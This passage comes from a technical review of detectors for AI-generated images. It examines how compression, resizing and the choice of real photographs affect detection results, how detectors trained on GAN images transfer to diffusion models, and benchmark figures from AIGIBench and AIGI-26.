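Grommelt and colleagues report that most of the photographs Wang and colleagues used in 2020 were JPEG images that had been resized and saved as PNG, while the fakes had never been compressed. They believe that random JPEG compression improved transfer partly by making the two classes more alike. This might help explain why compression improved the results on GauGAN much more than blur did.

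A more direct check comes from a version of GenImage in which Guillaro and colleagues compressed the fakes at about the same quality as the photographs. They tested published detectors, including several trained on ProGAN. RINE uses features from CLIP's intermediate layers, and LGrad uses the gradients of a pretrained network. The results on BigGAN were:

| Detector | Training fakes | AUC (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
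|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | ProGAN | 99.4 | 88.5 |
| Ojha's CLIP detector | ProGAN | 96.7 | 86.1 |
| Wang's detector | ProGAN | 70.9 | 58.4 |
| NPR | ProGAN | 56.9 | 56.3 |
| LGrad | ProGAN | 18.7 | 28.9 |
| B-Free | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 94.1 | 68.7 |

Transfer from ProGAN to BigGAN therefore doesn't depend on a difference in compression, at least for the two detectors based on CLIP. B-Free's AUC suggests that BigGAN images also have something in common with Stable Diffusion images. But the BigGAN images are still much smaller than the photographs, so size may contribute to all these results.

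NPR's low score is harder to interpret, because compression may have disturbed the differences between neighbouring pixels that it measures. Its results on Synthbuster are more informative, because all the images there are stored losslessly. Its balanced accuracy on DALL-E 3 images was 0.6%, so it must have classified at least 98.8% of the photographs as fake. A detector that had learned to associate compression with real images would make this mistake. But that can't be the whole explanation, because NPR also classified nearly all of the DALL-E 3 images as real, and they were uncompressed too.

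The choice of photographs can change how a detector classifies images from the same generator. Guillaro and colleagues compared DALL-E 3 images based on two photograph collections, testing each set against photographs from the same collection. Scores from the detector RINE could cross the threshold from one collection to the other. The method used to match image sizes also affects results. Pandey matched large camera photographs to generated images in two ways. When he shrank the photographs, a detector trained on autoencoder copies found 4.4 points more fakes than SimLBR, which was trained on 162,000 Stable Diffusion images, but when he cropped them, it found 9.7 points fewer.

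### Traces that compression erases

Compressing all test images the same way removes a false cue, but it can also damage the real trace. To separate the two effects on Chameleon, Pandey made two altered versions of the fakes. One matched the photographs in dimensions and compression. The other was resized and compressed just as strongly but kept the fakes' original proportions, which isolated the effect of the processing. SimLBR detected 84.0% of the original fakes and 75.8% of the fully matched ones. The processing accounted for 5.8 points of that 8.2-point drop, and the loss of the size cue for only 2.4.

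The detector trained on autoencoder copies gives clearer evidence that processing erases a trace. Its training photographs and copies were compressed identically, so it couldn't have learned to use compression as a cue. Yet shrinking test images to three-quarters of their size and saving them at JPEG quality 75 lowered its detection rate by 19 points, from 97.4%, even after Pandey reset the threshold using photographs processed the same way.

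Detectors differ in what evidence they lose when images are compressed. *Look Closer* gives results for several GANs after JPEG compression, although it doesn't establish the quality setting. Ojha's CLIP detector was 98.6% accurate on both CycleGAN and GauGAN, while LGrad was 57.2% accurate on CycleGAN and 49.7% on GauGAN. The compressed images still contained enough evidence for Ojha's detector to identify them reliably, but LGrad couldn't use it.

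### Images from social networks

Social networks shrink and compress pictures differently. Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to each of three platforms and compared them with the versions they got back. Under the rules they inferred, a 1024×1024 StyleGAN face becomes 720×720 on Facebook, at a JPEG quality between 61 and 92, and 800×800 on Telegram, at quality 85. X keeps the original size but compresses the image at quality 87.

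X doesn't alter images of 768×768 pixels or smaller, so a 512×512 Stable Diffusion image stays unchanged. If a detector does better on Stable Diffusion images than on StyleGAN images after both are shared on X, the difference may be due only to compression.

Guillaro and colleagues simulated an upload by shrinking images to between 70% and 100% of their size and saving them at JPEG quality 70 to 100. Balanced accuracy fell from 87.0% to 49.9% for NPR and from 96.1% to 81.3% for Corvi's detector, but stayed at about 86% for B-Free. Guillaro's team also collected 1,400 copies of viral images, both real and fake. Within a day of the first post, most detectors were below 70% accuracy, while B-Free averaged about 92% even many days later. *So-Fake* (2025) also reports clear drops for many detectors after reposting or re-encoding.

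Chameleon's images come from the web. Generators usually produce images whose sides are multiples of 64 pixels, so a fake with other dimensions has probably been resized or cropped. Pandey's detector detected 75% of fakes with both sides a multiple of 64, but only 42% of those whose sides weren't multiples of 8. For the same two groups, SimLBR detected 87% and 83%.

### Checks on a transfer result

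A claim that a detector transfers to a new generator is more credible if the study meets these conditions:

- A simple classifier that sees only the file format, dimensions and compression settings can't separate the real images from the fakes.
- The same software saved both classes with the same settings. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), for example, used identical quantisation tables for every image.
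- The study accounts for compression and resizing that happened before the researchers obtained the photographs. Cozzolino and colleagues did this for their coding-cost detector by reporting compressed and uncompressed photographs separately.
- Compressing or resizing a losslessly stored photograph doesn't make the detector more confident that it is real.
- Photographs and fakes show the same subjects, and the result holds with photographs from a second collection.
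- If the researchers resized or cropped images to match them, they tried more than one method and measured the effect of the processing alone.
- The study reports real accuracy and fake accuracy separately, at a threshold chosen without any fakes from the new generator.
- The new generator doesn't share a decoder or other final layers with the one used in training, unless the claim is only about generators that do.

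## Whether detectors built on GAN images work on newer generators

Few of the image generators people use today are GANs. If a detector trained only on ProGAN recognised images from non-GAN generators, that would be strong evidence for a widely shared trace that is not specific to GANs. Published results include both near-perfect detection and near-total failure, sometimes for the same detector.

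### The GAN-like part of a diffusion model

A GAN generates an image in one pass. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over dozens of steps. To train one, developers add noise to photographs and have a network learn to predict that noise, without using a discriminator.

Removing noise from every pixel of a large image takes a lot of computing, so many models use latent diffusion, which removes the noise from a much smaller grid. For a 512×512 image, Stable Diffusion works on a 64×64 grid with four values at each position. A convolutional decoder then doubles the grid's width and height three times by copying values and applying learned filters, much as ProGAN does.

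Part of the decoder's training also resembles a GAN's. An encoder shrinks photographs to the small grid, and the decoder learns to restore them. Training the decoder only to match the originals tends to blur fine detail, so latent diffusion adds a discriminator that scores small patches of the restored picture. Taming Transformers and DALL-E Mini predict a sequence of codes instead of removing noise, but they use a similar decoder, called a VQ-GAN, that is also trained with a discriminator.

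A trace that these models share with GANs could come from the decoder's upsampling or its adversarial training. GLIDE and ADM (also called guided diffusion) help separate the two because they work directly on pixels and have no such decoder, though their networks still upsample.

### Spectra and transfer in 2022

Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, averaged the residuals of 1,000 images per generator, as Marra and colleagues had done for GANs, and computed the spectrum of each average. The spectra had strong peaks for all the GANs and VQ-GANs tested, and for Latent Diffusion, Stable Diffusion and GLIDE. The peaks for ADM and DALL-E 2 were much weaker. GLIDE has no adversarially trained decoder, so its peaks show that a generator can leave this kind of trace without one.

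They then tested four detectors trained on ProGAN images. Gragnaniello's ResNet-50, which does not halve the image resolution in its early layers, performed best. In the harder of two tests, they took a random crop of every image, resized it to 200×200 pixels and compressed it at a JPEG quality between 65 and 100. They also trained the same network on Latent Diffusion images and repeated the test.

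| Accuracy / AUC (%) | Spectral peaks | Trained on ProGAN | Trained on Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | strong | 79.0 / 99.1 | 52.9 / 80.6 |
| StyleGAN2 | strong | 63.3 / 94.8 | 58.0 / 85.0 |
| Taming Transformers | strong | 56.2 / 94.3 | 78.2 / 97.3 |
| DALL-E Mini | strong | 62.3 / 95.4 | 73.9 / 97.3 |
| Stable Diffusion | strong | 58.1 / 93.7 | 99.7 / 100 |
| Latent Diffusion | strong | 52.4 / 89.4 | 97.1 / 99.9 |
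| GLIDE | strong | 51.8 / 90.0 | 62.5 / 96.2 |
| ADM | weak | 50.6 / 77.2 | 52.9 / 81.9 |
| DALL-E 2 | weak | 50.0 / 64.4 | 50.4 / 74.2 |

The ProGAN detector had an AUC of at least 89% on every generator with strong peaks and at most 77% on the other two. Resizing moves the peaks to other frequencies, so the detector probably relied on something that accompanies strong peaks rather than on their exact positions. Its accuracy on all five diffusion models was still below 60%.

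The detector trained on Latent Diffusion did best on Stable Diffusion, which has nearly the same design. It did next best on the two generators with VQ-GAN decoders, while ADM and DALL-E 2 images were again hard to detect. Having a similar decoder therefore predicted transfer better than being a diffusion model did, but the decoder doesn't explain everything, since the AUC on GLIDE was 96.2%.

Much of the low accuracy came from the threshold. Corvi and colleagues averaged the scores of the two detectors and recalibrated them for each generator, using only two photographs and two generated images. Mean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 87.8%, with no change in AUC. Accuracy was still only 66.9% on DALL-E 2 and 70.8% on ADM, where the scores of real and generated images overlapped more.

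The AUC on DALL-E 2 was 94.9% in the easier test, which left the files unaltered, and 64.4% in the harder one. But the easier test used JPEG files for photographs and PNG files for fakes, so compression may explain part of the higher score.

*Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) extended the comparison to more generators. Even the most sophisticated ones left artifacts, and the spectra of their images differed from those of photographs at middle and high frequencies. The paper also warns that a generator can reproduce biases in its training images. Some of what looks like a generator's trace may therefore come from those images.

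More recent evidence shows that a detector can learn a lot from a decoder alone. In *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted DINOv3 into a detector and trained it on photographs and copies passed through Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder, with no diffusion step. It averaged 96.4% balanced accuracy on eight benchmarks of diverse generators. The result doesn't show whether the useful trace came from the decoder's upsampling, its adversarial training or something else.

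### Training on ProGAN alone

AIGIBench, the 2025 benchmark that Li and colleagues used to test detectors on newer GANs, also directly tests detectors trained only on GAN images. The researchers trained 11 detectors on 72,000 ProGAN images of cars, cats, chairs and horses, then tested them on images from GANs, diffusion models, face-swapping programs and the web. The table shows how four of the detectors performed on five diffusion models, and the last column gives the range of their accuracy on real images in these five tests.

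| Correctly labelled (%) | FLUX.1-dev | Midjourney v6 | DALL-E 3 | Imagen 3 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's detector | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 98 to 99 |
| Ojha's CLIP detector | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 87 to 92 |
| NPR | 98.5 | 84.1 | 38.6 | 92.1 | 96.9 | 55 to 77 |
| SAFE | 99.9 | 96.7 | 1.7 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 73 to 91 |

Wang's and Ojha's detectors labelled nearly all the generated images as real. A new threshold wouldn't have made Ojha's detector work on FLUX.1-dev, where its average precision was 39.6%. Random scores would give about 50%, so the detector tended to rate FLUX images as more real than the photographs.

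SAFE, by contrast, detected at least 94% of the images from four of the five diffusion models without training on any diffusion images. NPR did nearly as well on most of them but mislabelled many more real photographs as generated. Both detectors examine fine local detail, where upsampling should leave traces.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that the trace is specific to GANs. SAFE, which was trained only on images from a GAN, detected almost every FLUX image. But it detected only 6% to 14% of the images from five face-swapping programs in AIGIBench that Li and colleagues classify as GANs. These fakes are unusual, though, because a swapped face may cover only part of a picture.

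Strong compression can stop SAFE from detecting fakes. When Li and colleagues saved the test images at JPEG quality 50, a version of SAFE trained on both ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 detected none of the fakes, compared with 63.0% before. NPR's fake accuracy fell from 41.9% to 0.2%, and both detectors labelled every photograph as real. The compression may have erased the trace, or the detectors may have learned to treat compression as a sign of a real image. The fake accuracy of Ojha's detector fell less, from 71.5% to 33.0%.

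### Twenty-six generators from 2025 and 2026

*AIGI-26* tests detectors on images from much newer generators and reduces the differences in file format. It has 253,200 images, half of them real and half generated. The generated images come from 26 generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026. Sixteen are open models, such as FLUX.2-klein and Z-Image-Turbo, and ten are closed, such as GPT-Image-2, Midjourney V7 and Nano Banana Pro.

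The real images come from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web pictures, and the researchers matched them to the fakes by topic and scene. They used the same eight image sizes for real and fake images, removed all metadata, and saved every file as a JPEG at quality 100 with identical settings.

They then ran 15 existing detectors with weights published by other researchers. They also retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection and tested them on the remaining 95%. They tested the retrained versions on two other modern datasets as well: DailyBench, which has seven generators, and Treasure-37, the 37 newly generated categories in a dataset from *Fleet* (2026). AIDE, in the table below, combines features of an image's content with low-level traces.

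| (%) | Published weights: accuracy | Real accuracy | Fake accuracy | AP | Retrained: accuracy on AIGI-26 | On DailyBench | On Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's detector | 52.8 | 96.2 | 9.4 | 59.2 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| NPR | 51.8 | 98.1 | 5.4 | 56.5 | 70.5 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Ojha's CLIP detector | 52.9 | 54.8 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 62.0 |
| SAFE | 50.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 51.6 | 57.9 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
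| AIDE | 49.7 | 99.3 | 0.1 | 51.0 | 87.1 | 52.3 | 64.1 |

With the published weights, Wang's detector caught fewer than one in ten fakes. Ojha's correctly classified about half of each of the real and fake sets. No detector had an average precision (AP) above 59.2%, so the scores barely separated real images from fake ones, and a different threshold would have helped little.

The detectors behind these figures probably weren't trained on GAN images alone. *AIGI-26* took most of its detectors, including all five in the table, from the AIGIBench repository, and its supplement doesn't list the training images behind each set of weights. According to the description accompanying the AIGIBench weights, Li and colleagues trained them on images from both ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. If those are the weights in the table, the failure extends to detectors that had already been trained on images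 from a latent diffusion model.

SAFE had the most striking drop. In AIGIBench, its version trained on both generators detected 99.8% of FLUX.1-dev images, but the published weights detected only 0.2% of the fakes here. The cause is unclear because both the generators and the file preparation had changed, and the researchers did not test the same images without JPEG compression. Retraining raised SAFE's accuracy to only 57.9%, which suggests that these files contain little of the evidence SAFE is designed to use.

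Images from newer generators are still detectable. Wang's detector reached 84.8% accuracy after it was retrained on only about 240 fakes per generator, so its original weakness was in what it had learned rather than in its network design.

The researchers' own detector, MAFDNet, was 88.5% accurate. It combines fixed filters for texture, neighbouring pixels and colour differences with a summary of the spectrum. The spectral part alone was 70.6% accurate, and the filters alone were 80.9% accurate. Without the colour differences, the full detector's accuracy fell to 83.0%. The kinds of statistics first studied in GANs therefore still help detect images from 2026 generators, at least after retraining. The spectral figure may understate the evidence in the highest frequencies, because MAFDNet shrinks its input to 128 pixels before computing the spectrum.

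### What the retrained detectors learned

Unfamiliar generators can't fully explain the lower accuracy on DailyBench and Treasure-37. GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large appear in both AIGI-26 and DailyBench, and at least eleven of Treasure-37's generators are also in AIGI-26. MAFDNet was trained on images from Nano Banana 2, but its AP on that generator was 99.5% in AIGI-26 and only 49.4% in DailyBench.

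The retrained version of Wang's detector was less accurate on DailyBench than on AIGI-26, almost entirely because it mislabelled more real photographs. Its accuracy on generated images was 83.5%, close to the 86.6% it had reached on AIGI-26, but its accuracy on real photographs fell from 83.1% to 48.8%. It labelled about half of the new photographs as fake, whereas the detector with its old weights labelled nearly everything as real. AIDE's accuracy on real photographs fell even more, from 86.1% to 20.7%.

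One possible reason is that the detectors learned what AIGI-26's photographs looked like after preparation. The real and generated images had the same final JPEG settings, but they were processed differently before that. The researchers cropped and resized the web pictures to fit the eight sizes, whereas the generators produced images at those sizes. For the widest format, the researchers also extended photographs with mirrored and smoothed edges. A detector could use marks of this processing to recognise real images and then misjudge photographs without them. The different subjects and styles in the other collections may also have contributed.

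### How many flagged images are fake

AIGI-26 contains equal numbers of real and generated images, but most places where someone might use a detector don't. Let π be the share of images that are fake, F the fake accuracy and R the real accuracy. Among the images that the detector flags, the share that are really fake is

$$\frac{\pi F}{\pi F + (1-\pi)(1-R)}$$

Suppose a website receives 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are fake. With its published weights, Wang's detector would flag 94 of the fakes and 342 of the 9,000 photographs, so about 22% of its flags would be correct. The other rows in the table use the retrained version's results on each dataset.

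| Wang's detector | Fakes flagged | Photographs flagged | Flagged images that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights, AIGI-26 | 94 | 342 | 22% |
| Retrained, AIGI-26 | 866 | 1,521 | 36% |
| Retrained, DailyBench | 835 | 4,608 | 15% |
| Retrained, Treasure-37 | 800 | 3,960 | 17% |

The retrained detector catches nine times as many fakes, but nearly two-thirds of its flags are still false alarms. At the DailyBench error rates, a flagged image is only slightly more likely to be fake than one picked at random. For 90% of its flags to be correct while it catches 86.6% of fakes, the detector could mislabel only about 1% of photographs. It mislabeled 17% in the AIGI-26 test.

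### Adding generators to the training data

If a detector fails because it has learned patterns specific to one generator, training on more generators should help. To test this, Park and Owens (2024) collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators in *Community Forensics*. Most of the generators were latent diffusion models that hobbyists and companies had posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and many of those were modified versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers took about 400 images from each of these models.

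The main experiment increased the number of models used to generate the training images while keeping the total number of images fixed. Detection improved for every type of generator tested. The gains were largest for GANs and pixel-based diffusion models, even though all the added models used latent diffusion.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2020 with images from up to 20 ProGANs. Here too, each model's individual trace may matter less as more models are added. The improvement on GANs also suggests that latent diffusion models and GANs share some detectable traces.

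Park and Owens also found that including different architectures in the training data helped significantly, so using many variants of one design is not a full substitute. They got good results by training whole networks, including ones that started from CLIP's weights. Ojha and colleagues had found that training all of CLIP's weights on ProGAN alone ruined its ability to detect images from other generators, so the number of generators in the training data may matter more than whether the weights stay frozen.

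Most of the generated images were PNG files, while the photographs kept their original formats, so differences in compression could have inflated the scores. These differences are less likely to explain the improvement, because they were present however many models were used.

Adding one generator to the training data has mixed effects. Li and colleagues trained their detectors first on ProGAN and then on ProGAN plus Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives averages over all 25 test sets.

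| (%) | ProGAN only: real accuracy | Fake accuracy | With Stable Diffusion 1.4: real accuracy | Fake accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's detector | 99.0 | 8.1 | 98.2 | 11.6 |
| Ojha's CLIP detector | 91.1 | 35.4 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| NPR | 78.3 | 58.0 | 93.8 | 41.9 |
| SAFE | 91.1 | 67.2 | 96.8 | 63.0 |

Training on images from one older diffusion model helped Ojha's detector most. On FLUX.1-dev, its accuracy on fake images rose from 2.4% to 86.6%, and its average precision rose from 39.6% to 79.5%. The direction it had learned from ProGAN was wrong for FLUX, and the older model's images were enough to correct it. But it also mislabelled many more real photographs as fake. NPR and SAFE raised fewer false alarms but missed more fakes.

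The detectors did poorly on fake pictures from online art communities with either training set. When trained on images from both generators, Ojha's detector found 51.2% of these fakes, and the other ten found between 5% and 12%, including SAFE at 8.5%.

### Why results from the same year disagree

Ojha's CLIP detector was 52.9% accurate in *AIGI-26* but averaged 88.6% in *RED* (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Both figures measure accuracy, so the difference must come from the training or test images. Mu and colleagues retrained the detector on GenImage's mixture of BigGAN and diffusion images and tested it on six collections. It was 85.2% accurate on one collection of GPT-Image-2 pictures that people had shared on Twitter, so recent generators are not always difficult for it.

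The choice of real photographs may matter as much as the choice of fake images used for training. In their main comparison, Mu and colleagues took every real test image from ImageNet, which also supplied GenImage's photographs. The comparison therefore did not test detectors on photographs from an unfamiliar collection, which were the retrained Wang detector's main weakness on DailyBench.

*Layer Consistency Matters* (2026) found that every detector trained on ProGAN performed poorly on Chameleon, a collection of convincing fakes from the web. Mu and colleagues report 92.7% for Ojha's detector on the same fakes, but it was trained on GenImage and tested with ImageNet photographs in place of Chameleon's own.

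Results can vary with the choice of generators even within one study. Mu and colleagues found that NPR was 90.9% accurate on GenImage and 50.5% on EvalGEN, a set of newer text-to-image generators. Its average precision on EvalGEN was 42.5%, so changing the threshold wouldn't have helped.

Some of the highest published scores are AUCs rather than accuracies. For example, Giakoumoglou and colleagues report a mean AUC of 97.4% for FOX in their main comparison on 14 unfamiliar generators.

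AUC can make a detector look much better than accuracy does. The best detector that Corvi and colleagues trained on ProGAN had an AUC of 93.7% on compressed Stable Diffusion images, but an accuracy of only 58.1%. Depending on which figure is reported, the detector looks either successful or little better than guessing.
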